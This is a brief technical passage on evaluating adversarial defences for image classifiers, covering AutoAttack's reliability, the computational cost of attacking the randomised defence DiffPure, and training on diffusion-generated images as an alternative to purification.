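Ordinary feedforward networks have the clearest advantage in reliable evaluation. AutoAttack is fairly dependable for them, but not for randomised defences such as DiffPure. Lee and Kim's attack on DiffPure used 200 steps with 20 random draws each, or 4,000 gradient computations per picture, each through a diffusion model. Testing a detector requires an attack designed around the signal it uses, though Tramèr's comparison can expose an implausible claim without any attack.

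A diffusion model may also be more useful during training than as a purifier. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a WRN-28-10 adversarially trained with a million additional generated images reached 61.66% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 15 points more than the same architecture with DiffPure. This approach uses the diffusion model only to generate training data, so the finished classifier still needs only a single pass.
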